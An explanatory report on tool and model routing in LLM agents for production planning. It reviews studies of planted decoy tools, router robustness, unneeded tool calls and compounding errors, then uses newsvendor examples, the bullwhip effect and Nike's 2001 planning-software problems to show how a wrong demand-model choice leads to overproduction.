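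In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted unsuitable tools in an agent's catalogue, each designed to expose one kind of mistake, and gave eight language models 120 tasks. One kind of planted tool closely resembled the right tool in name and description, but its description revealed that its data was out of date. Agents using the six commercial models called it in an average of 2.1% of the tasks where it was present, compared with 14.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.7% for Qwen3-8B, two small open models. Larger models seem less likely to be misled by a similar name if the description states the difference.

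Averaged over all kinds of planted tools, the share of calls that went to a planted tool ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model's price and reputation did not always predict its rate. GPT-5.2, then a leading model, sent 17.8% of its calls to planted tools, while the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 3.4%. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict error rates in an ordinary catalogue, which may contain fewer alternatives or ones that models are less likely to choose.

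*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) presents evidence that when a language model chooses the wrong tool, it usually hasn't overlooked the right one. The study measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context as it writes, in cases where the model had chosen the wrong tool. The correct tool had received the most attention in 80% of these cases, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the correct tool within the prompt or listing it twice repaired at most 23% of the failures, whereas intervening in the later step that turns attention into a choice repaired 59% to 91%. The interventions are stronger evidence than the attention measurements, since high attention alone doesn't show how the model used the information. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by reordering the catalogue.

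### Long catalogues

Long tool catalogues use up context and contain more plausible wrong choices. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that the success rates of several language models declined as the number of irrelevant tools increased.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, analyze the shortlist mathematically. Suppose a catalogue has N tools, R of them are useful for the task, and the router shows K to the agent. If the router picked those K tools at random, the chance of including at least one useful tool would be

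P(random) = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then measure how much better the router does than chance, in bits:

selectivity = log₂(P(observed) / P(random)).

Each additional bit doubles the router's success rate relative to chance. One example is a catalogue of 58 tools, four of which are assumed to be useful. In a documented case, the definitions of these 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens.

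| Tools shown | Chance that a random shortlist contains a useful tool | Selectivity of a perfect router |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

As a rule of thumb, selectivity becomes negligible once K × R / N reaches 3 to 5. A 99% success rate is then almost no evidence that the router chooses well, because a random shortlist would succeed about as often.

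The calculation by Repantis and colleagues doesn't alone establish their conclusion that agents with long lists of tools will struggle to choose. It describes the shortlist, and the agent still has to choose from it. A list of all 58 tools involves no selection by the router, yet a language model may choose very well from it. In Rai's main test, the Qwen agent saw all 42 tools in the plain MCP configuration and completed 86% of the tasks, far more than random choices would have achieved. The formula also counts a shortlist as successful if it contains one useful tool, although many tasks need several. Repantis and colleagues say their prediction still needs testing on complete agents.

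The paper's only test of the effect on answers used documents. When a language model received 100 documents instead of 10, its accuracy in sorting texts by topic fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each condition had only 50 questions, but the result fits the idea that extra material distracts the model.

Shortening the list has its own risk, as Rai's results with 2,000 tools show. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) compared 12 mostly small models and found that the most common selection error was leaving out a needed tool, which made up 52% to 94% of selection errors. A router therefore has to balance distracting the model with too many tools against omitting one it needs, and the right shortlist length depends on how many tools the task requires.

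### Descriptions that omit when a tool is unfit

Tool descriptions usually state what a tool can do, but they are less helpful if they leave out when not to use it. For example, the factory's seasonal model needs several years of sales data. If its description only says "forecasts products with a yearly pattern", the router may select it for a fan that went on sale last month.

In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, the most effective trap for strong models was a tool description with exaggerated claims. On average, the six commercial models called such a tool in 21.6% of the tasks where one was present. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, for example, GPT-4.1 skipped the ordinary unit converter and called an "advanced" one that advertised research-grade power. The second most effective trap, at 9.4%, was a tool whose description didn't mention that it required a login. These errors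 were partly the catalogue's fault, because the router had no direct statement of the requirement.

Such omissions also occur outside experiments. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites research that found frequent defects in real MCP descriptions, and other work in which editing a description increased a tool's use more than tenfold. This bias may be harmless when two tools are equally suitable, but if one demand model has a more appealing description than the others, the router may select it for products it doesn't fit.

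Missing information can also cause failures after a correct choice. Rai removed the notes that described the form of each tool's results to agents in code mode. Success fell by 39.5 percentage points for Nemotron and 22.7 for Gemma, but by only 1.7 for Qwen, so the omission may go unnoticed with some agents.

### Routing by topic instead of difficulty

A model router is supposed to send difficult requests to the strong model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* tested whether three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock do this. It used questions simple enough for the cheap model to answer as well as the strong one, so an ideal router would have sent them all to the cheap model.

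| Router | Simple programming tasks | Easy LeetCode problems | One-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| LLM scorer | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% |

*Share of questions sent to the strong model. LeetCode is a website with programming exercises.*

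The open routers evidently reacted to the topic, because adding words from mathematics or programming to requests on other subjects changed the route in 98% of cases on average. The commercial routers did better on programming but still sent most one-step arithmetic to the strong model.

A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions that went to the strong model from 100% to 0%, because their scores were so close together. The researchers suspect that the training data is responsible, since its programming and mathematics examples mostly favored the strong model, but labelling enough of the data to confirm this would have been expensive.

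In an extreme version of this error, a router always makes the same choice. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes trained routers that sent practically every request to the smallest model, because that was the correct label for 79.3% of the examples. They were therefore right 79.3% of the time on similar requests, a figure that can hide the failure. On medical exam questions, such a router reached 39.2% accuracy, while an oracle would have reached about 83%.

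A question's topic gives a router some useful information. Lee found 29 of 294 questions that the best single model got wrong and another model got right in both runs. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task picked a model that solved 21 of these 29. Seven of the eight misses were programming tasks. Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

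This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues, who found a large gap even within topics such as mathematics. They attribute this gap to routers learning which models are strongest on average instead of which will succeed on a particular request. Questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of the benchmarks but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further training together improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The two studies used different models and questions, and Lee's sample is much smaller. Routing by topic probably achieves the easy gains but leaves the requests that need closer judgement.

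Demand forecasting falls into the second category. All three of the factory's demand models belong to the same topic, so a router that only recognizes topics can identify a forecasting request but can't choose among the models. To choose, it needs details about the product, such as the length of its sales history and whether the factory has planned a discount, and the planner's request may not contain these details.

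### Unneeded tool calls

Sometimes the right route is no tool at all. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a rate for unneeded calls. If α is the share of questions a language model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway, then

overuse = α × β.

If a model can answer 80% of the questions unaided and calls a tool on 40% of those, its overuse rate is 32%. On school mathematics, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was above 50%. That model is now old, but newer ones also overuse tools.

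In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on school mathematics. They sorted each model's questions into simple ones, which it usually answered correctly without tools, and complex ones. Six leading models averaged about as many tool calls per question on simple questions (0.53) as on complex ones (0.58). Access to tools raised their average accuracy on complex questions from 16% to 46% but lowered it on simple ones from 93% to 86%.

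Part of that contrast may be a statistical artefact. Questions counted as simple if a model answered them correctly in the first round, sometimes by luck, so accuracy on them would have fallen somewhat in the second round even without tools. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple questions and Gemini 3 lost 11.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.9.

In a separate test, every available tool was irrelevant to the question. The leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models did so 37.5% of the time.

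Zeng and colleagues attribute unnecessary tool calls to two causes. First, the models' tool use bore little relation to what they could answer unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it almost always got right without help. Second, training often rewards only a correct final answer, so unnecessary calls carry no penalty. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, tool calls fell by about two-thirds in a small model and 61% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy.

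An unneeded call wastes time and can also disclose information. If the factory's router searches the web for a motor price that is already in the supplier's email, it sends search terms outside the company for no benefit.

### Stages tuned separately

A choice that looks good for one stage can make the next stage worse. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, written for the World Economic Forum, describes an example from a master's project at MIT. Teo and a co-author built agents that corrected errors in suppliers' invoices for a large company and tested four combinations of language models on the same 44 invoices.

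The most expensive combination resolved 91% of the invoices without human help, compared with 95% for a budget combination and 100% for a mid-priced one. All the failures occurred in one task, detecting duplicate invoices, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules. The strongest model tended to hesitate over borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

A score of 91% on 44 invoices means four failures. If the premium and mid-priced combinations were equally good, and four invoices were each resolved by only one of them, the same combination would resolve all four by chance one time in eight. The test therefore doesn't prove that the cheaper combination is better, but it does show that a higher price doesn't guarantee a better result.

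One combination kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. This was supposed to save money, but it used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to sort out messier text first. A router that judged the document reader only by its own price would have rated the switch as an improvement. The *AgentOpt* experiments mentioned earlier showed the same kind of dependence between roles.

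More checking didn't help in this test either. Teo compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back for another attempt. The supervisor design was slower and resolved the same invoices. However, the errors in the test invoices were clearly defined, and a second attempt might be more useful for ambiguous errors.

If the cheap model's summary of the supplier's email leaves out that half the motors will arrive in October, the strong model may reason soundly and still propose an order the factory can't fill.

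### How errors compound

An agent makes many routing choices in one task, so a low error rate per choice can lead to a high error rate per task. If each choice is right with probability p, and the choices are independent, the chance that all n are right is pⁿ. For example, if each choice has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

| Each choice is right | 5 choices all right | 10 choices all right | 20 choices all right |
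|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

To get all ten choices right in 98% of tasks, the router would need to be right about 99.8% of the time on each.

Real choices are rarely independent, because errors often cluster on difficult requests, as they did in the duplicate invoices and in the questions that few language models could answer. Suppose the router is always right on four-fifths of the factory's tasks, which concern familiar products, and right on 90% of choices in the remaining fifth. Its average is still 98%, but all ten choices are now right in 87% of tasks, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer tasks. With a 98% average, the share of tasks with ten correct choices can range from 80%, if no task has more than one error, to 98%, if every task with an error has all ten choices wrong.

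Clustering improves that figure but makes the remaining failures harder to handle. If the factory's errors all concern new products, a planner who relies on the 98% average will overestimate the router's accuracy on those products. Adding a second router as a check may not help much, since Lu and colleagues found that different routers tend to fail on the same questions.

Errors can also cause further errors. If the router picks the promotions model by mistake, later steps may treat the discount as a fact and choose tools accordingly. This doesn't change the 82% figure, which counts only tasks without any error, as long as each choice is right 98% of the time when all the earlier ones were right. But it does increase the damage in the other 18% of tasks.

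An agent may notice a mistake and correct it. In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, GPT-5.2 later called a correct tool in 55% of the tasks where it had first chosen a planted one, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. Runs that recovered succeeded about half the time, compared with roughly one in six runs that didn't recover.

An agent can recover from a wrong selection only if it gets a sign that something is wrong. A tool that requires a login returns an error, so the agent can try another. An unsuitable demand model still returns a forecast and no error message, so the order tool may commit the factory's machines before anyone compares the forecast with actual sales.

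## How does an unfit demand model lead to overproduction?

After the router chooses a demand model, that model's forecast goes through several calculations before it becomes a production order. These calculations usually use the forecast without checking it. If the router picks the promotions model in a month without a discount, the forecast will be too high, and the factory will make too much even if every later calculation is correct.

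*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) surveys systems of this kind. In one design, a language model coordinates specialized forecasting models and uses their outputs in the final prediction. This division of labor is sensible because current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialized models.

### From forecast to production order

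Altendorfer, Felberbauer and Jodlbauer (2018), in *Effects of Forecast Errors on Optimal Utilization in Aggregate Production Planning*, simulated factories that use a common planning method. It turns a monthly forecast into production in four steps:

1. A long-term plan converts the forecast into monthly production quantities and sets the number of shifts.
2. A master schedule splits these quantities into daily ones and combines them with the orders customers have already placed.
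3. A materials calculation subtracts existing stock, determines which parts the factory needs and issues production orders with start and end dates.
4. Short-term control decides the sequence in which the machines process these orders.

The long-term plan calculates the stock of each product with the equation

stock at the end of the month = stock at the start + production − forecast.

Real stock depends on what customers buy, not on the forecast. Suppose the forecast for a kettle is 1,400, the factory makes 1,400 and customers buy 1,000. The plan shows no change in stock, but the warehouse holds 400 more kettles. The plan doesn't show these extra kettles until someone enters the real stock level.

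In the simulation, each long-term plan applied for four months. The master schedule had to cover the larger of two running totals, customers' orders or planned production, so low orders did not reduce production below the plan. If the kettle factory worked this way, an error of 400 units a month could grow to 1,600 before the next plan corrected it. The plan also sets the shifts, so the factory may have committed staff and machine time to kettles that nobody has ordered.

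### The newsvendor rule

Demand may turn out higher or lower than even a good forecast, so the forecast alone doesn't determine how much to make. The newsvendor model is the standard method for choosing that quantity when a product has a single selling season. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The model needs a probability for each possible level of demand, not just an average.

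Seoul National University's *Betting on Uncertain Demand*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rule from two costs:

- Cu is the margin lost on each missed sale, which equals the price minus the unit cost.
- Co is the loss on each unsold unit, which equals the unit cost minus the salvage value (what a leftover unit brings in when the season is over).

Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is Q units or fewer. Making one more unit at that point brings an expected loss of Co × F(Q), because the unit may remain unsold. It also brings an expected gain of Cu × (1 − F(Q)), because a customer may want it. As Q grows, the expected loss rises and the expected gain falls. Profit is highest where the two are equal:

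Co × F(Q) = Cu × (1 − F(Q)),

which gives

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The factory should therefore make the quantity at which the probability of covering all demand equals Cu / (Cu + Co), the critical ratio. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the quantity is

Q = μ + z × σ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the critical ratio.

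The slides apply the rule to a wetsuit from the surfwear company O'Neill. Each suit costs $110, sells for $190 and brings in $90 if left over, so Cu is $80, Co is $20 and the critical ratio is 0.80. The company's forecast was 3,200 suits. Based on the errors in its earlier forecasts, the slides assume that demand has a mean of 3,192 and a standard deviation of 1,181. The best order is then about 4,200 suits, 1,000 more than the forecast, so ordering well above the forecast is not necessarily a mistake.

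### What the wrong demand model costs

Suppose the fictional factory makes a kettle for one last season before a new design replaces it. Each kettle sells for $50, costs $20 to make and brings in $10 if left over. Cu is $30, Co is $10 and the critical ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75, which corresponds to z = 0.6745. Real demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 kettles and a standard deviation of 200.

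If the router picks the steady-sales model and that model describes demand correctly, the factory makes

Q = 1,000 + 0.6745 × 200 ≈ 1,135 kettles.

The next step is to calculate how many sales the factory can expect to miss. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Determination of Expected Profit for Newsboy for Uniform Demand* gives the formula, which despite the title applies to normal demand:

L(z) = φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)).

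Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The result is in standard deviations, so it has to be multiplied by σ to give units. (The last line of the handout leaves out this multiplication, although an earlier line includes it.) For the kettle:

- L(0.6745) = 0.3178 − 0.6745 × 0.25 ≈ 0.149.
- Expected missed sales are 0.149 × 200 ≈ 30.
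- Expected sales are 1,000 − 30 = 970.
- Expected leftovers are 1,135 − 970 = 165.
- The expected mismatch cost is 165 × $10 + 30 × $30, or about $2,540.

Suppose the router picks the promotions model, which forecasts a mean of 1,400 with the same standard deviation. The rule gives 1,400 + 135 = 1,535 kettles. Customers still want about 1,000, so we calculate missed sales from real demand: z = (1,535 − 1,000) / 200 ≈ 2.67, where L(z) is only 0.001. The factory misses almost no sales but has 535 kettles left over, at a cost of about $5,360.

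If the forecast were just as far off in the other direction, at 600, the factory would make 735 kettles and miss about 274 sales.

| Forecast mean | Kettles made | Expected missed sales | Expected leftovers | Expected mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (correct) | 1,135 | 30 | 165 | $2,540 |
| 1,400 (too high) | 1,535 | 0.2 | 535 | $5,360 |
| 600 (too low) | 735 | 274 | 9 | $8,300 |

Even the right model has a mismatch cost, because nobody can predict demand exactly. Routing to the wrong model adds about $2,820 to that cost when the forecast is too high and about $5,760 when it is too low. Overproduction costs less here because each leftover kettle costs $10 and each missed sale costs $30.

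With a thin margin, the high forecast becomes the more expensive one. If the kettle sold for only $25, Cu would be $5 and Co would still be $10, so the high forecast would cost about $3,210 and the low one about $2,440. Salvage value can also be negative, for example if the factory has to pay for disposal, which makes overproduction more expensive.

With a critical ratio of 0.75, the factory should expect some unsold kettles in three seasons out of four even if the forecast is right, so leftovers alone don't prove that the router chose the wrong model. A surplus of 535 or more kettles is stronger evidence, because it would occur in only about 2% of seasons after a correct forecast.

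A demand model can also cause overproduction when its average is right but its spread is too wide. If it gave a standard deviation of 400 instead of 200, the factory would make 1,270 kettles and have about 278 left over, at a cost of about $3,030. The factory would also make 1,270 if the model returned 1,135 as its recommended production quantity and the agent mistook this for expected demand, because the agent would add the safety margin of 135 a second time. Seoul National University's slides recommend keeping the forecast separate from the choice of quantity. Each tool description in an agent's catalogue should state whether the tool returns expected demand or a recommended production quantity.

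The newsvendor rule assumes that leftover units lose value at the end of the season. If the kettle will still sell at full price next month, a surplus only adds storage costs and ties up money, and the factory can make fewer kettles that month. A wrong route therefore does the most damage when products are seasonal or about to be replaced.

### Mismatches that push forecasts upward

A promotions model typically estimates how much a discount raises sales. If past discounts raised kettle sales by 40%, a forecast of 1,400 may be accurate for a month with a discount. If the agent enters that no discount is planned, a well-designed model should return a forecast close to ordinary demand. The forecast is too high if the agent enters a campaign that doesn't exist, or if the model was trained only on weeks with discounts.

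Clearance sales can carry the error into the next season. According to the slides, demand should include only what customers would have bought at the regular price. In their example, 600 of a season's 1,000 sales were at a discount. In the kettle example, the factory sells about 1,000 kettles at $50 and clears the other 535 at $10. If the sales record leaves out the price, the next forecast may start from all 1,535 sales. The newsvendor rule would then set production at 1,670 kettles, even if the router had gone back to the steady-sales model.

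Shortages distort the record in the opposite direction. A factory that made 735 kettles can't record more than 735 sales, although customers wanted about 1,000.

Another mismatch occurs when a demand model extends a trend past its peak. Suppose the factory sold 400 desk fans in May, 600 in June, 800 in July and 1,000 in August. A model that extends the trend in a straight line calculates

forecast = latest level + months ahead × monthly increase.

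The trend model forecasts sales of 1,200 fans for September and 1,600 for November, when few people buy fans. The further ahead the factory has to plan, the larger the error becomes. A steady-sales model that averages the last three months would forecast 800 for September, which is also too high. The seasonal model can avoid these errors because its data includes the fall in sales after earlier summers.

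Methods for steady sales also work badly for products with rare orders. Suppose hotels order 100 heaters every five months, an average of 20 a month. A common method for steady sales is exponential smoothing, which updates the forecast each month:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast),

where α is the weight on new information. With α = 0.2, the monthly forecast settles into a cycle of about 30, 24, 19, 15 and 12 heaters. The average is 20, which is correct. But if the factory plans its next run just after an order has emptied the warehouse, it uses the forecast of 30. Over five months it would make 150 heaters for an order of 100.

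Croston's method, from 1972, deals with this by estimating the size of an order and the interval between orders separately, then dividing the size by the interval. For the heaters, this gives 100 / 5 = 20. However, the method still has a smaller upward bias when the intervals vary. Suppose it estimates the interval as four months half the time and six months the other half. The estimates average the correct five months, but the forecasts are 100 / 4 = 25 and 100 / 6 = 16.7, which average 20.8. A common correction multiplies the forecast by 1 − α/2, which lowers it by 10% when α is 0.2 and may lower it slightly too much. Croston's method is therefore a reasonable choice for a router to make when orders are rare, but the forecast may still be biased.

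Finally, duplicate orders can look like demand. If kettles are scarce, a shop that wants 500 may order 500 from each of two wholesalers and plan to cancel whichever order arrives later. The factory then receives orders for 1,000. Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. Software can create duplicates too, as in the earlier example of an order tool whose confirmation never arrived. A better router wouldn't solve this problem, because every demand model in the catalogue would use the same inflated record.

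### How average accuracy can hide a bias

Mean absolute error, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average size of the error regardless of its direction. Bias is the average of forecast minus demand, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one demand model's forecast is 100 units too high in six months of the year and 100 too low in the other six, while a second model's is 100 too high every month. Both have a mean absolute error of 100, but the first has a bias of zero and the second a bias of +100. If the factory makes exactly the forecast quantity each month, without subtracting unsold stock, the second model leads to a surplus of 1,200 units in a year. A router that ranks demand models only by mean absolute error would rank the two equally.

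Averaging across products can also hide a bias. The slides list O'Neill's forecasts and the actual demand for 33 wetsuits. The forecasts add up to about 31,100 suits and demand to about 27,200, so the company forecast 14% more suits than customers wanted. Yet the average ratio of demand to forecast across the products was 99.75%, which makes the forecasts look almost perfect.

The average conceals this because a suit with a forecast of 90 counts as much as one with a forecast of 6,490. The surplus came from the three suits with the largest forecasts:

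| Wetsuits | Total forecast | Total demand | Forecast minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest forecasts | 13,490 | 8,157 | +5,333 |
| Other 30 | 17,590 | 19,047 | −1,457 |

The reason may be statistical. Some forecasts are among the largest partly because they are too high, so the largest forecasts as a group tend to overshoot. The table covers only one season, and three products are too few to establish a lasting pattern. Still, the factory should compare total forecasts with total demand, in units or in money, before it trusts an average over products.

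### The bullwhip effect

Most factories sell through other companies, and each company in the chain may make its own forecast. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) describes the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in demand cause large swings in production. The paper attributes this effect to companies along the chain failing to agree on suitable order quantities, citing Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997).

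A simplified chain shows how this happens. Kettles go from the factory to a wholesaler, then to a retailer and then to customers. All three companies expect next month's demand to equal this month's, and each wants to hold one month of expected demand in stock. When demand rises, a company therefore has to replace what it sold and also increase its stock:

order = this month's demand + change in the stock target.

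Customers normally buy 1,000 kettles a month. In the first month below, they buy 1,100, and then demand returns to normal.

| Month | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

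A 10% rise in sales leads to an 80% rise in production. In the second month the factory makes nothing and still has 200 kettles more than its target stock. The chain uses up the extra stock over the next few months if the kettle stays on sale. But if a new design replaces it after the first month, the 700 kettles made beyond what customers bought become surplus, on top of the normal stock.

A wrong route can start the same process without any change in demand. Suppose customers buy 1,000 kettles, but the retailer's router picks a promotions model that forecasts 1,400. The retailer raises its stock target by 400 and orders 1,400. The wholesaler treats this order as demand and orders 1,800, and the factory makes 2,600. An error in the retailer's software can therefore make the factory overproduce even if the factory's own router worked correctly.

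The example exaggerates the effect because each company bases its forecast on a single month. Averaging several months would dampen the swings, but the companies would react more slowly to real changes. The retailer could also share its sales figures, so that the factory knows customers are still buying 1,000 kettles. Jannelli and colleagues note that such coordination takes time and money, and that companies often have their own goals. They propose that AI agents negotiate order quantities between companies, which researchers have begun to test in simulations.

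### Nike's planning software

In 2000 and 2001, Nike had too many of some shoes and too few of others after it introduced new planning software. The case shows how forecasting and ordering errors can lead to surplus stock, although no AI agent was involved.

On 26 February 2001, Nike (2001) warned that it would earn $0.34 to $0.38 per share that quarter instead of the $0.50 to $0.55 it had predicted. Its chairman, Philip Knight, blamed weak US footwear sales and complications with new systems for planning demand and supply. CNNfn's *Nike issues 3Q warning* (2001), published the same day, attributed the shortfall to the weak footwear market.

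The software came from i2 Technologies. One program predicted demand and another planned production. *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002), a court opinion on a shareholder lawsuit, quotes Nike's finance chief, Donald Blair, who told analysts that the software initially did not perform as expected. Nike had to order some shoes before it had firm orders from its customers, and it ordered too many. For other shoes, it placed customers' orders with the factories too late.

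Duplicate orders were part of the problem. Nike's spokesmen said some orders went into both the old and the new system, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which draws on documents from the shareholders' lawsuits, adds that the two i2 programs used different business rules and data formats. The system ignored some orders and duplicated others. It also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer check what they had asked each factory to make.

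The size of the surplus is less certain. The shareholders alleged that Nike had accepted up to $90 million worth of poorly selling shoes and was short of $80 million to $100 million worth of popular ones. The court made no finding on these figures, because at that stage it had to take factual claims as true. King dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately show what Nike's executives had known, but the shareholders were free to file an improved version.

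Nike's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2001), confirms that the new system had led to both surpluses and shortages. But total inventory had risen by only 4% since the previous May, from $1,446 million to $1,505 million, and inventory in the United States had fallen slightly. The alleged $90 million would be about 6% of the total. These figures suggest that Nike's main problem was the wrong mix of shoes, although they don't show how much stock it had already sold at a discount.

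The software's effect on profit is also hard to isolate from the report. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, fell to 38.2% from 40.5% in the same quarter a year earlier. Nike attributed the fall to more clearance sales at lower prices, fixed costs spread over lower revenue than expected, and a weak euro. The software caused only some of the clearance sales.

The shortages probably cost Nike more than the surplus. Nike estimated that the overproduced shoes could reduce that quarter's profit by up to $15 million and would take six to nine months to sell, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive. CIO puts the lost sales at more than $100 million, or about $40 million in lost margin at a gross margin of around 40%. The estimates are rough, but Blair also told analysts that the shortages were the larger problem in the short term. This fits the kettle example,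 where a missed sale loses more than an unsold unit.

Nike and i2 disagreed about the cause. In the magazine CFO, i2's finance chief, Bill Beecher, accepted some responsibility but said that Nike had not followed the standard method. It had declined to use i2's template for the clothing industry, and the customized version strained the software. Analysts told the magazine that Nike's data was inadequate for the forecasts it wanted. A project manager at another sports company said that Nike had asked for too much detail and tried to forecast too far ahead, but he had heard this from i2's consultants. According to CIO, Nike later acknowledged that the software had been slow and buggy and that Nike's planners had not had enough training.

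Even the price of the software is in dispute. Reports often give $400 million, but one analyst told CFO magazine that the figure was his estimate for three systems Nike was installing. Nike told CIO magazine that the i2 system had cost $10 million.

Nike's spokesmen confirmed the duplicate orders, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence that Nike had chosen an unsuitable forecasting method. The claim about the method is the judgement of CIO magazine, which argues that predicting sales from past figures never suited a company whose retailers commit to orders months in advance.

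In spring 2001, Nike stopped using i2's demand program for short- and medium-range sneaker planning. It moved this work to a system that relied more on actual orders and invoices, but kept the i2 program for clothing. Roland Wolfram, a Nike executive, told CIO that the company relied more on computer models for products that sold reliably, and more on planners' judgement and conversations with retailers for new or volatile products. Nike's planners chose a forecasting method for each type of product, much as the factory's router does.

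## What have tests of AI agents in stock and production planning found?

An AI agent that plans production can lose money in three ways. It may choose an unsuitable demand model (a wrong route), give a suitable tool the wrong data (wrong inputs), or calculate a poor production quantity from a sound forecast (wrong reasoning). Any of these can leave a factory with unsold goods, but a better router helps only with wrong routes.

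The $50 kettle from the newsvendor example shows how the losses compare. In the wrong-inputs case below, the warehouse already holds 300 kettles, but the agent's stock query returns nothing, so the agent assumes there are none.

| Mistake | Kettles available for the season | Expected mismatch cost | Added by the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,135 | $2,540 | – |
| Wrong route: the promotions model forecasts 1,400 | 1,535 | $5,360 | $2,820 |
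| Wrong inputs: the agent overlooks 300 kettles in stock | 1,435 | $4,390 | $1,850 |
| Wrong reasoning: the agent makes only the average demand | 1,000 | $3,190 | $650 |

### A language model with and without a solver

In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) tested whether a language model should calculate orders itself. They generated 70 scenarios for small businesses, each with true values for demand, delivery time, storage costs and the cost of running out of stock. A small language model played the manager and described each business in everyday language. It had been trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people who had played the same role, so its answers could be vague or contradictory.

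The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In the hybrid system, a language model questioned the manager and filled in a table of parameters. Conventional optimization software, a solver, then calculated a rule for when and how much to order.
- GPT-4o questioned the manager and proposed a rule itself, without a solver.
- GPT-4o received the true values in a file and proposed a rule without any conversation.

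They then simulated each rule under the true conditions. On average, the hybrid system's costs were 32.1% lower than GPT-4o's when GPT-4o worked from a conversation, and 33.4% lower when it was given the true values. Having the true values made no detectable difference to GPT-4o's costs (p = 0.66), so its main weakness was reasoning.

In one scenario, a bicycle repair shop had room for 80 units. After the conversation, GPT-4o advised the manager to reorder whenever stock fell to 89 units and to bring it up to 80, which is impossible. When given the true values, GPT-4o respected the limit, but its rule still gave too little protection against unusually high demand.

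The test favored the solver because demand mostly followed standard statistical distributions that the solver could use directly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had no software for the calculation, whereas current agents can often write and run code. A test of one model can't establish Duan and colleagues' claim that larger language models will not remove the need for a solver. The hybrid system's advantage was 26.8% with a one-day delivery time and 33.8% with seven days. Duan and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with delivery time, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the results varied widely and came from only 15 and 11 scenarios.

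The hybrid system contains a small router of its own. It can set orders with a classic rule, which refills stock to a target whenever it falls below a certain level, or with a neural network trained by trial and error. The system simulates both and picks the one with the lower score:

score = average cost + e^(−λ) × standard deviation of cost.

Here λ is the user's tolerance for risk, from −10 to 10. The test used 10, at which the second term almost disappears and only the average cost matters.

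This router simulates both options before choosing, so it doesn't have to rely on their descriptions. But the simulation uses the demand that the manager described, so if the manager is wrong, the router compares the options under the wrong conditions. The experiment compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the router's selection contributed. A factory could similarly test its demand models on past sales before choosing one.

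### When demand and deliveries change

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested less predictable conditions in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In their simulation, a seller repeatedly orders one product. Demand may rise, fall or change suddenly, and some orders arrive late or never. Of the 1,320 cases, 720 used artificial demand and 600 used sales data for 200 products from the fashion retailer H&M.

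They compared an established ordering formula, a language model and two combinations of them. In one combination, the formula recommended a quantity and the language model decided how much to order. In the other, the language model estimated demand and the formula calculated the order. The score is profit divided by the maximum a seller could earn by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. An overall loss counts as zero.

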